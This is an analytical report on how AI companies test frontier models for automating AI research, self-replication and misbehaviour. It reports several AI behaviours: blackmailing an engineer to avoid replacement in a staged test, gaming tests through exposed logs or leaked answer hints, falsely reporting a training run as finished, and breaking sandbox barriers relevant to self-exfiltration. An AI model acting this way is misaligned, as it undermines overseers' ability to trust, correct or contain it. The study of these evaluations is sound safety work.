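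OpenAI-Proof Q&A consists of 20 problems from OpenAI's own research, each of which delayed a major project by at least a day and took a team more than a day to solve. They include unexpected drops in performance, strange measurements during training and subtle bugs. The model gets the code and the records of the training runs, and has one attempt to explain what went wrong.

The GPT-5.5 card, which OpenAI published in April, has results from two more tests. One of them, MLE-Bench, uses 30 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best machine-learning model for a given set of data. The AI has to design and train an entry, and it succeeds if the entry would earn at least a bronze medal, which depends on how it compares with human competitors' entries.

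The other addition, the Internal Research Debugging Evaluation, uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments that took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. It also includes six tasks in which the model isn't told what to look for and must find misbehaviour or faulty training environments that researchers had already found in real experiments. OpenAI expects debugging to be an early sign of wider research ability, because it requires searching through a lot of material but doesn't require building anything new.

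| Test | GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monorepo-Bench | Close to GPT-5.2 models | Slightly above earlier models | Dropped |
| OpenAI-Proof Q&A | 5.8% | No higher than 5.8% | Dropped |
| Research debugging | Not in the card | 50.5% (median) | 78.05% |
| MLE-Bench | Not in the card | Above GPT-5.4 Thinking | Revised version, score in a chart |

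Several entries in the table are comparisons because OpenAI put the scores in charts and described them in the text only relative to other models. The 5.8 per cent on OpenAI-Proof Q&A is little more than one problem in 20. On the debugging test, GPT-5.5 did not significantly improve on GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI also made very rough estimates of how long each bug would have taken a researcher, and found that the model was less reliable on bugs that would have taken longer. In that analysis, the model passed if it gave any help that would have let the researcher resume progress, including a partial explanation.

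In that section of the GPT-5.5 card, the sentence that rules out the High level refers to the previous model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. The sentence is probably left over from the earlier card. The similar debugging scores suggest that OpenAI would have reached the same verdict for GPT-5.5, but the card should have named the right model.

### Two tests that did not last

OpenAI changed its set of tests with GPT-5.6 in July. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, explains that Monorepo-Bench was becoming saturated and that a review of OpenAI-Proof Q&A had found that some of its problems could not be solved under the test conditions. In February, OpenAI had used exactly these two tests to rule out High for GPT-5.3-Codex.

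The flaw in OpenAI-Proof Q&A only slightly weakens that conclusion. OpenAI did not say how many of the 20 problems were impossible. If five were, GPT-5.3-Codex solved about 8 per cent of the rest, and if ten were, it solved about 12 per cent. Both figures are low. The flaw would have mattered more with a stronger model, because one that solved every solvable problem would have scored only 75 or 50 per cent.

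A more basic problem is that the test has no score for an individual engineer. Whole teams at OpenAI needed more than a day for each problem, so a mid-career engineer working alone might fail most of them too. A score of 5.8 per cent shows that a model can't replace those teams on their hardest problems. Without a human score, it is much weaker evidence that the model falls short of a single competent engineer, the standard OpenAI uses to define its threshold.

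Saturation affects Monorepo-Bench differently. When models score close to the highest achievable score, a large difference in ability produces only a small difference in results. The February finding that GPT-5.3-Codex performed "close to" earlier models could mean that it was no better at this work, or that the test had little room left to show an improvement. Readers would need the actual scores and an estimate of the maximum to tell which.

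### OpenAI's newer suite

The newer suite keeps the debugging test, revises MLE-Bench and adds three others.

In KernelGen 1P, the model writes kernels for OpenAI's own hardware. Kernels are the small programs that do the core arithmetic on an AI chip. Each kernel must give correct results and run faster than a baseline, without tricks such as moving the calculation to another processor or faking the timing.

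In NanoGPT, the model gets one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, and code for training a small language model. It has to reach a target quality in as little training time as possible. The score is the share of the original training time that it saves:

score = (baseline time − new time) / baseline time

A score of 0 means training the model no faster than the baseline, and 100 per cent would mean training it instantly. The best human solution scores 72.38 per cent, so it trains the model about 3.6 times as fast as the baseline. OpenAI wrote that Astra beats GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, on this test, but cautioned that success with a small model doesn't demonstrate the ability to plan and run training at the largest scale.

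PostTrainBench Lite tests how well an AI can carry out the later stage of training, in which developers turn a raw language model into a useful one. The AI gets a raw model, one H100 GPU, internet access and five hours, and has to choose the training data and method itself. The test pairs each of three small open models with each of four benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and coding, for 12 combinations in total. A score of 0 means that the trained model is no better than the raw one, and a score of 1 means that it matches or beats a reference version that has already been through this stage. A score of 1 is impressive for five hours' work, though the AI can concentrate on one benchmark, whereas a released model has to be good at many things.

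MLE-Bench Revised has 72 problems, including competitions from 2025 and 2026, and lets the model submit up to three entries and see their scores before choosing a final one. OpenAI scores an entry by its rank among strong solutions that it generated using a system with extra computing power, whereas the original test measured whether a model could win a medal in a competition between people. The new version is probably better at telling strong models apart, but a rank among generated solutions doesn't show how the model compares with a human engineer. OpenAI acknowledged that the revised test is closer to saturation than the original, but argued that it gives more useful information.

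### A threshold without a number

Astra's score of 78.05 per cent on the debugging test, or 32 of the 41 bugs, is the most informative in this part of the card. If those bugs are a fair sample of this kind of work, the result is consistent with a true success rate of roughly 63 to 88 per cent. The increase since April is large, but the two figures may not be exactly comparable, because GPT-5.5's median of 50.5 per cent doesn't correspond to a whole number of bugs. OpenAI must have averaged several runs or given partial credit.

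OpenAI wrote that Astra was still below its "indicative threshold for High capability" on this test, but did not say what the threshold is. It could be 95 per cent, or it could be 80 per cent, in which case Astra missed it by one bug. People outside the company also cannot check whether OpenAI set the threshold before or after it saw the result.

OpenAI does publish such numbers in the same card for four biology tests, with an indicative threshold for each and an explanation of where it comes from. The threshold for a virology test is 31 per cent, based on how the top fifth of 36 experts performed. The threshold for a test of laboratory troubleshooting is 36.4 per cent, based on 12 experts. Astra exceeded both. OpenAI gives no comparable threshold for the debugging test, although it has the researchers who fixed the bugs and could report how often a colleague unfamiliar with the experiment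 finds the cause.

On 22 September, OpenAI added an appendix on two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and placed both below High. They scored slightly lower on debugging than the GPT-5.6 models they succeeded, and Sol also did worse than its predecessor on KernelGen. The appendix describes Astra as below the "Critical threshold" on the debugging test, whereas the main text gives the threshold as High. This is probably a slip, but it changes the claim considerably, because a model can be well above High and still far below Critical.

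OpenAI had also placed all of the GPT-5.6 models below High in July, and it did the same for the August versions of Sol and Luna. It has therefore rated every one of its models from GPT-5.3-Codex to Astra below High for AI research, even though the tests changed and the only score that readers can track rose by more than half in five months.

### Anthropic's tasks and the point at which they saturated

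Anthropic attached human working times to its tests, which makes them easier to interpret. Its main suite included five tasks:

- **Kernels.** The model speeds up a piece of AI chip code. Anthropic estimated that making it 300 times faster would take a human expert about 40 hours.
- **Time series.** The model builds a forecasting system from past data, and the score is the size of its errors.
- **Model training.** The model speeds up the training of a small language model on ordinary processors. A fourfold speed-up corresponds to between four and eight hours of expert work.
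- **Robot control.** The model trains a simulated four-legged robot to follow movement commands. The mark it has to beat represents about four hours of expert work.
- **Compiler.** The model gets the specification of an unfamiliar programming language and has to write a compiler, a program that translates code in that language into instructions a computer can run. Passing 90 per cent of the harder checks corresponds to about 40 hours.

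The hours are Anthropic's estimates of how long skilled people would need. They can support the claim that a model can do a particular task that would take an expert a day or a week, but not that it can do every task of that length, because each task tested has a clear goal and a score that the model can repeatedly try to improve.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 0.604 on a second suite of research tasks, just above the rule-out level of 0.6 (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic still concluded that the model was below the threshold for replacing a junior researcher, although the tests could no longer support that conclusion alone.

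In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests and that they no longer provided useful evidence for ruling out the threshold. It reported the scores for completeness, expected to stop using the tests, and now based its conclusion mainly on a survey of its own staff.

Opus 4.6's scores illustrate the saturation. It sped up model training by a factor of 34, when a fourfold speed-up counted as most of a day's expert work. On the kernel task, it reached a 427-fold speed-up with an improved scaffold, more than double its result in the standard setup. It also comfortably passed the threshold for robot control. The compiler task was still hard for it, and it passed only about two-thirds of the harder checks.

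Making the same five tasks harder would not have solved the problem. If replacing a junior researcher takes a hundred skills and the suite measures five of them, a model that lacks one of the five can't do the job, but a model that has all five might have all, some or none of the other ninety-five.

Anthropic's later cards rely more on comparisons between models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, covers automated AI research and concludes that the model does not extend the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, likewise describes it as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 trails the company's larger models on almost every benchmark.

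As with OpenAI's defence of GPT-4.1, the argument then depends entirely on the evidence for the stronger model. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi accepted the comparison for Opus 5 but criticised Anthropic because the autonomy tests were "fully saturated", it was going on "vibes", and it showed no sign of fixing this. "Vibes" is a harsh word for a structured survey, but thezvi is right that the comparisons can't solve the problem with the tests, because uncertainty about one model carries over to the next.

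### Google, Meta and xAI

Google relies on RE-Bench, on which the starting code scores 0 and a strong expert's reference solution scores 1. When METR built the test in 2024, it had 61 experts make 71 eight-hour attempts. About a quarter of the attempts matched or beat the reference solution. A model can therefore average less than 1 and still outdo many experts given eight hours.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score of 0.73 means that, on the five tasks Google used, the model got about three-quarters of the way from the starting code to a strong expert's solution. Google's conclusion that it could not automate AI research was reasonable, because five short problems are a small part of research. But the score alone would not reassure a reader who knew how the experts had done.

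The average rose above 1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose card is dated 19 February 2026. Google DeepMind still placed the model below its alert level for AI research. As with OpenAI's debugging test, the company does not state what score would have changed its conclusion. It can be defensible to set an alert level above the point where a model beats the expert solutions on average, but the company needs to explain why beating them is not enough to reach it.

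Meta has much less of a record, and its Llama 4 card contained no autonomy results. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine companies, credits Meta with adding provisions on loss of control to its safety framework. The reviewers judged the industry's efforts of this kind "entirely inadequate". Such provisions are promises about how a company will handle a risk, so they can't replace test results.

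The reviewers were blunter about xAI, finding "gaping holes" in its evaluations, "no AI R&D data", and no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. Their findings match the two Grok cards of August 2025 and April 2026, but don't cover the Grok models that xAI released over the summer, because the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026.

### What became of the self-replication tests

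Self-replication was the first autonomous ability tested in a system card, in ARC's 2023 evaluation of GPT-4. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each ran their own versions of the test for about two years afterwards. All three then dropped self-replication as a threshold.

Anthropic tested Claude 3 Opus in early 2024 on tasks that a model might need to do to survive on its own. The tasks included setting up an imitation of Anthropic's service, planting a hidden flaw in an open-source language model and writing a simple worm, a program that spreads from one computer to another. The model stayed below Anthropic's warning level. In October 2024 Anthropic rewrote its policy and replaced the threshold for autonomous replication with a checkpoint based on software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

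In March 2024, Google DeepMind published self-proliferation tests of its Gemini 1.0 models. The tasks involved steps such as opening an email account, creating a Bitcoin wallet and installing a language model on a new server. The researchers divided the tasks into milestones and estimated how much expert help a model would have needed to finish, so a failed attempt still showed how far the model was from succeeding. They found no strong dangerous capability. Google's first safety framework, published in May 2024, had a threshold for a model that could rent hardware and keep copies of itself running, but the February 2025 version dropped it. With that version, Google introduced the tests of stealth and situational awareness that appear in the Gemini 2.5 Pro card.

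OpenAI's cards in late 2024 and early 2025 had a category called "model autonomy". In the card for its reasoning model o1, the tasks included renting a graphics chip and getting a language model to run. Models did well on some steps but did not reliably complete the main tasks. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework and made autonomous replication a "research category", which it studies without setting a threshold.

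Testing for research ability does not justify these decisions, even if a model good enough to do AI research is also good enough to rent a server. A developer needs to know when a model first becomes able to copy itself, and that probably happens long before it can replace a researcher. Eleven of the open models in the Fudan study could already copy themselves in a simple setting, and no one thought those models could do a junior researcher's job. A finding that a model is below the research threshold therefore provides little reassurance about replication.

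The remaining evidence in OpenAI's cards is indirect. In April 2026 OpenAI wrote that it had no evidence that GPT-5.5 had the long-range autonomy needed to succeed in "self-exfiltrating", meaning copying itself out of the company's systems. It based this on substitute tests such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, and on limits that staff had noticed when the model pursued a goal for a long time. This is a reasonable basis for believing that the model probably couldn't escape, but it is weaker evidence than a failed attempt at the real task would be. OpenAI also did not give a TerminalBench score above which it would change its conclusion.

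The September results weaken that kind of reassurance further. Sandbox Bench, a cybersecurity test that OpenAI reports, has 22 targets that protect or confine other software. Astra succeeded against 10 of them, including four of the five runtimes (environments in which programs run) and one of the three proxies that control outgoing traffic. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna each succeeded against one target. Because OpenAI rates Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, it has encrypted the files that contain the model and monitors all of Astra's tool use.

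Breaking through a barrier is only one step in self-replication. The model would also have to move a very large set of files without anyone noticing, pay for suitable hardware and keep running. The Sandbox Bench result does not show that Astra could do all this, and OpenAI's safeguards are designed to stop it. But the difficulty of breaking through barriers used to be one of the main reasons for thinking self-replication was out of reach, so an end-to-end test would be more useful now than when the companies were running such tests.

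### Reading high, low and missing scores

OpenAI responded cautiously to high scores on its cybersecurity tests. In February, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its tests of cyberattack skills. One of them tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack on a simulated network by itself, and the model succeeded in 80 per cent of the scenarios. OpenAI described passing all three as "necessary but not sufficient" for the High level. It had no definite proof that the model had reached that level, but it applied the High safeguards because it could no longer rule it out.

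In AI research, Anthropic faced a similar situation with Opus 4.6 and looked for other evidence that the model was below the threshold. Either response can be right, depending on how good the other evidence is. If a model scores high, any claim that it is below the threshold depends on other evidence in the card.

High scores can also come from mistakes in a test. In one network scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex was supposed to find a flaw in an encrypted connection but instead recovered the password from system logs that the testers had left exposed. After OpenAI fixed this, the model found the intended flaw. In a biology test that OpenAI retired in September, some versions of its model saw "single_true" in the name of a setting on the test computer and inferred that each question had exactly one right answer. Such shortcuts look like ability unless developers read through the model's attempts.

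Refusals can make a score misleadingly low. On one of the biology tests, Astra scored 63 per cent, below the threshold of 80 per cent. Counting refusals as correct answers, which OpenAI does to get a cautious upper limit, raised the score to 90 per cent. A model has more reason to refuse a task that involves breaking into a server or copying itself without permission than one that involves fixing bugs. A low score on a self-replication test is therefore convincing only if the developer reports how often the model refused.

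A missing score may mean that the developer didn't run the test, ran it but didn't publish the result, or relied on another model's results. OpenAI reports only two of the five AI research tests for GPT-6 Sol and Luna. Both models did worse than Astra on debugging, and OpenAI placed Astra below High, so if that judgement is right, the smaller models are probably below High too. Readers can't make the same inference for Grok, because xAI has not published AI research results for any model that could serve as an upper limit.

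## Staff surveys, progress measures and company judgement

When Claude Opus 4.6 saturated most of Anthropic's task tests in February 2026, the company turned to the people who worked with the model. It had done this before on a smaller scale. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, already had a section on an internal survey, in which heavy users estimated that the model made them about twice as productive at the median and more than three times on average. (A few very large answers can pull an average up like that.)

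### The surveys

Anthropic surveyed 16 employees about Opus 4.6. The key question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools, the model could be a drop-in replacement for an L4, the company's grade for an entry-level researcher. Five people at first chose an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been judging a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. After these follow-up conversations, it reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

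METR saw the questionnaire when it reviewed Anthropic's Risk Report, a separate document that makes the same argument. The most damaging point in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is that the lowest answer option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Fifteen people who each put the chance at 45 per cent would have ticked the same box as fifteen who put it at 1 per cent.

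The wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic named the survey after ASL-4, the safeguard level at stake, and told respondents at the start that their answers would help rule it in or out. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR also learned that one of the five people in the follow-up never directly answered the question. It suggested that it would be more accurate to say that 15 of the 16 put the chance below 50 per cent and one did not answer.

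Based on its own randomised trials, METR doubted that staff can accurately judge how much AI tools help them. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they were allowed to use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but people may still be poor at estimating their effect.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original Risk Report. The newsletter writer Zvi reached a similar view in *Claude Opus 4.6*. He thought that Anthropic was right to release the model, but that its process was breaking down and could not be trusted to get the right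 answer by Opus 5.

In April 2026, Anthropic surveyed 18 employees about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. One thought the model was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50 per cent chance of becoming one after three months of work on its scaffolding. Respondents said its weaknesses included managing a vague task for a week, understanding the organisation's priorities, research taste and checking its own work. Anthropic did not follow up with them this time, but suspected that the numbers would have fallen if it had.

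If the one and the four were different people, five of 18 took the possibility seriously, compared with five of 16 in February before the follow-ups. It is odd that the answers barely changed, since Mythos Preview was well above the earlier trend in capability. Perhaps the staff expect more of an entry-level researcher as the models improve, or perhaps the question is too coarse to capture the difference. The sample is also small. Even if the 18 were chosen at random, one "yes" would be consistent with about 1 to 26 per cent of the staff holding that view, and Anthropic does not explain in the card how it chose them.

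Anthropic described the results as consistent with Mythos Preview not being a drop-in researcher. Zvi objected that the company should have asked whether the results ruled out its being one, and he thought they didn't. His question is the better one when the aim is to rule out a capability. Still, 17 of 18 staff saying "not yet" is some evidence, as long as they would notice when the model did become a drop-in researcher.

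### The officer's judgement

Anthropic based its conclusion about Mythos Preview mainly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its framework, and no longer mainly on the survey. It had rewritten the framework, and the threshold was now a model that could either replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or automate research enough to dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. After talking to employees and observing their work, the officer decided that the model did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones.

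Anthropic conceded that the basis for this judgement was "inherently difficult to make legible". The model does very well on any task defined clearly enough to become a formal test, so its remaining weaknesses show up mostly in work that is hard to score. Anthropic also wrote that it was less confident in the conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

The card describes three failures to give readers a sense of what the officer saw:

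- The model wrote a tutorial on making code run faster on a particular chip, and the user kept finding factual errors in it, even after twice asking for a fact-check. In the same session, the model reported that a training run had finished because it had mistaken the target for the progress made.
- A programmer asked whether Anthropic's own interface accepts two user messages in a row. The model correctly answered yes, then changed its answer to no, citing documentation from memory. It settled the matter with a quick test only after the programmer asked for one.
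- After speeding up some code, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, in the hope of a lucky measurement.

These weaknesses are believable, and a careful junior researcher would avoid most of them. But Anthropic found them by searching internal reports of problems, so they aren't evidence of how often such failures happen or how capable the model is overall.

The examples also relate mainly to the first half of the threshold, replacing researchers. In its review of the Opus 4.6 case, METR had pointed out that progress could still speed up greatly if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. Anthropic considered a dramatic speed-up without broad replacement unlikely, because it would require extraordinary specialised abilities that staff would notice. It also introduced a measurement that could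 partly test this judgement.

### How the slope test works

The measurement starts with a capability index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into a single number. Epoch AI, a research organisation, produces one, and Anthropic built its own version using about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The statistical method estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model on the same scale, so it can compare models that have been tested on different benchmarks.

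Anthropic then takes only the models that set a new record for the company, plots their scores against time, and splits the series at a chosen model. It fits one straight line to the scores before the split and another to those after it:

slope ratio = points per year after the split / points per year before the split

If the index rose by 15 points a year before the split and 22.5 after it, the ratio is 1.5, below the criterion of 2. The index would have to rise by 30 points a year after the split to meet the criterion.

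For Mythos Preview the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of the three preceding record-setting models marked the split, so at least one of the three results exceeded 2. The range is wide because the later line is fitted to only a few models. If two models came out four months apart and the second scored 5 points higher, the slope would be 15 points a year. Overestimating the second model's score by 2.5 points would raise the slope to 22.5. Mythos Preview's score is also particularly uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it.

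Anthropic calls the choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty. Anthropic's index does not match Epoch's public one. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could not get a clear explanation, but his best guess was that Anthropic's index includes more coding and agent tasks, while progress in mathematics has more influence on Epoch's at the high end. He would watch Anthropic's index more closely because he considers coding agents more important for starting a feedback loop.

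A single strong model can make the trend line steeper even if the faster progress does not last. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored lower than Mythos Preview, so it was not included in the calculation. In the September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration.

### Why the ratio doesn't reveal the cause

In the example with a ratio of 1.5, progress gained 7.5 points a year. More chips, more staff, one very good human idea or AI could account for the whole gain. Anthropic therefore uses the ratio as a screening test. If progress has not accelerated, the company is reasonably confident that AI isn't accelerating it, but an acceleration needs further investigation to find its cause.

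The screening test can miss a real effect. Suppose the easy ideas run out, so that people alone would now achieve only 8 points a year instead of 15, and AI adds the other 7. Progress stays at 15 points a year and the ratio is 1.0, which looks like no change, even though progress is nearly twice as fast as it would be without AI.

The screening test found an acceleration for Mythos Preview, but Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace of progress. The strongest, in Anthropic's view, was that the people behind the advances said in interviews that they had made them without significant help from the models of the time. Readers can't check this, because Anthropic gave the details of the research only to external reviewers.

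The second reason is that Mythos Preview's score reflects the work that went into building it, for which staff used earlier models. Its own effect on research will appear only in the scores of its successors. This is a fair defence of Mythos Preview, but it also means that the slope test can never rule out that a new model is speeding up research. By the time a doubling shows up in the index, the company will have been using the model that caused it for months.

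Anthropic's third reason is that faster researchers don't make progress proportionally faster. Technical staff surveyed estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI (geometric mean). But researchers also need computing power to try out promising ideas at scale. Anthropic estimated that the model had less than doubled the pace of progress, and that doubling it would require productivity to rise roughly another tenfold.

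The card gives no formula for this, but a simple one shows how much depends on it. Suppose the pace of progress grows with productivity raised to some power *e*:

speed-up of progress = (productivity gain)^*e*

If doubling the pace of progress takes a 40-fold gain, *e* is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds it up by about 30 per cent. If *e* were 0.5, the same fourfold gain would double the pace and the model would cross the threshold. So the conclusion depends on an estimate that Anthropic did not publish.

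Anthropic investigated early claims that the model had made major discoveries by itself and found them less significant than first reported. In some cases, the model had competently carried out a plan that a person had written. Anthropic acknowledges that it looked mainly at positive claims. Similarly, after the Opus 4.6 survey, it followed up only with the people whose answers implied higher risk. Checking only the evidence for higher risk may correct real mistakes, but it can only move the result towards lower risk.

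### How Claude can lead a quarter of the work without doubling the pace

Five days before releasing Opus 5.5, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The company had created the R&D Automation Index, which its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents as a way for the public to see how far AI is building its own successors.

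The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, no human involvement. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that AI at AL3 "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the internal platform that staff use most.

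The share of work done by Claude rose sharply, from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months, but the threshold concerns the speed of progress. If a project takes 100 hours of human work and Claude takes over 26 of them completely, with no supervision, people still have to do the other 74. The project then goes about 1.35 times as fast (100/74).

The work at AL3 probably speeds up too. If another 64 hours took half as long and the last 10 stayed the same, 42 hours would remain and the staff would work about 2.4 times as fast. Even then, the pace of progress would not double unless computing power and everything else kept up. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude produced code so quickly that human review became the bottleneck.

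Timing may also explain part of the difference. The August figure describes research whose results will mostly appear in later models. So the index and the Opus 5.5 card can both be right, and the pace could still double after a delay.

The index also has weaknesses. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built it from Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to rate the work. If a newer Claude tends to give more credit to AI, the index could rise without any change in the work. Anthropic wants other companies to publish similar figures, but Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is a risk.

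Anthropic also published some evidence outside the cards, including *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay on automated research. According to gentic.news's summary, the essay includes a March poll of 130 research staff, whose median estimate was that Mythos Preview increased output roughly fourfold. This sample is much larger than the sample of 18, and the result agrees with the card's figure, but a larger sample can't correct for an error that all respondents make.

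The essay also describes a more direct test of research taste, one of the weaknesses that staff had reported. Anthropic compared the next step a model proposed in a research session with the one a person had chosen. Opus 4.5's proposal was better 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent. Choosing one step is much easier than choosing a research programme, but the result should be read alongside the officer's judgement, and the card does not include it.

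### OpenAI's "research intern" and Google's silence

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in a company post, *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had built an "automated research intern". It had published the GPT-6 Astra card three days earlier. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities and judge the results.

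In the system card, OpenAI had placed Astra below its High threshold, which is the level of a capable mid-career research engineer. That is compatible with its later claim to have reached its intern-level goal, because an intern who needs direction can fall short of the threshold. But OpenAI bases the claim on "our measurements" without giving a pass mark, and it doesn't explain how far an intern is from High.

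Most of the post is about how much staff use agents. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure shows how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they can replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still adds a workday to the count. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices.

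The success figures are more informative. From January to July, agents succeeded more often at tasks of several levels of difficulty, although an AI classifier made those judgements. In the last six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. Researchers ran more experiments than ever, but they also had much more computing power, so OpenAI has the same attribution problem as Anthropic.

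In the post, OpenAI cited the "broader impression" of many employees that agents were speeding up research, but it published no staff survey. At about the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in a separate post that faster AI progress was creating new dangers. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

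Google has offered much less of this evidence. Its case for the Gemini 2.5 and 3.1 models rested on RE-Bench scores and alert levels, with no survey of how staff used the models. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Zvi complained that Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro often mentioned a test and said the company had learned a lot from it, but left out the results. He found several examples of the same omission in Anthropic's much longer card.

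### Insiders' knowledge and outside checks

Anthropic has a reasonable case for asking its staff, who give the model messy, long-running work that no benchmark includes and see when it loses track of the purpose. Some independent evidence supports their judgement. For the Mythos Preview card, outside testers gave the model an unpublished machine-learning problem. It rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6, but the testers found that it judged its own ideas poorly, tested hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. Anthropic's employees had reported similar weaknesses.

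Staff have an interest in the survey's result, because a model above the threshold means more safeguards and perhaps a delay. They may also exaggerate a model's abilities, as the early claims about Mythos Preview's discoveries suggest. A larger survey would reduce chance error but wouldn't remove either bias. Staff can judge what a model can't yet do in familiar work much better than they can estimate how quickly the whole company would have progressed without AI, which is the estimate the 2× criterion requires.

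Anthropic has since let outsiders examine more of the evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had written in its July card for Claude Opus 5 that the model did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. METR had access to a private version of the Risk Report and other internal data, so the disagreement can't be attributed to a lack of inside information.

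On the same day, METR published a broader assessment based on internal data and interviews with staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. This doesn't by itself contradict the Opus 5.5 card, because a company can double its pace by adding computing power and people as well as by using AI. But it does make it important to establish what caused the increase.

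Readers can't settle that question from the published assessment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. He promised a company report on the pace of progress and where Anthropic stands against its framework.

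## Tests of how models behave: self-preservation, sabotage and awareness of being tested

Task scores and staff surveys are evidence of what a model can do. Once a model can do serious damage, its developer has to argue either that the model won't try or that the company would stop it in time. OpenAI reached that point with Astra. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards had to cover both criminals using the model for cyberattacks and the model taking unauthorised actions on its own. The second danger depends on how the model tends to behave, which capability tests don't measure.

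Developers study how models behave in three ways. In a staged scenario, testers invent a situation that gives the model an incentive to misbehave and run the model through it many times. In an automated audit, a second AI model invents the situations, plays the user and simulates the responses of any tools, and a grading model scores the transcripts. This lets a company test far more situations than its staff could write. In a transcript review, the developer reviews transcripts of the model's real work, or of a replay of it, and counts the problems.

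Staged scenarios can cover events that ordinary work almost never produces, such as a model coming across the company's plan to replace it, but they may be unconvincing. Transcript reviews are more realistic, but they only cover chances to misbehave that happened to come up.

### Blackmail in the Claude Opus 4 card

Anthropic called the behavioural assessment in its May 2025 Claude Opus 4 card a first pilot. In the best-known scenario, the model works as an assistant at a fictional company. It reads emails implying that another AI system will soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Anthropic instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Even when the emails described the new system as more capable and sharing Opus 4's values, the model threatened to reveal the affair in 84 per cent of runs. Anthropic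 reported a higher rate when the new system seemed to have different values.

Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When it had other options, Opus 4 strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. The 84 per cent blackmail rate therefore doesn't predict how often the model would blackmail people in normal use. But it shows that Anthropic's training had not made the model unwilling to do so, which matters because the model reads people's email.

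Anthropic's account leaves out the number of runs and the full prompt. If there were 25 runs, the result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 65 to 94 per cent, but if there were 1,000, the range is only a few points wide. A more important omission is the rate for earlier models, which Anthropic wrote blackmailed the engineer less often but still in "a noticeable fraction" of runs. Without that rate, readers can't tell whether Opus 4 was slightly worse or several times worse.

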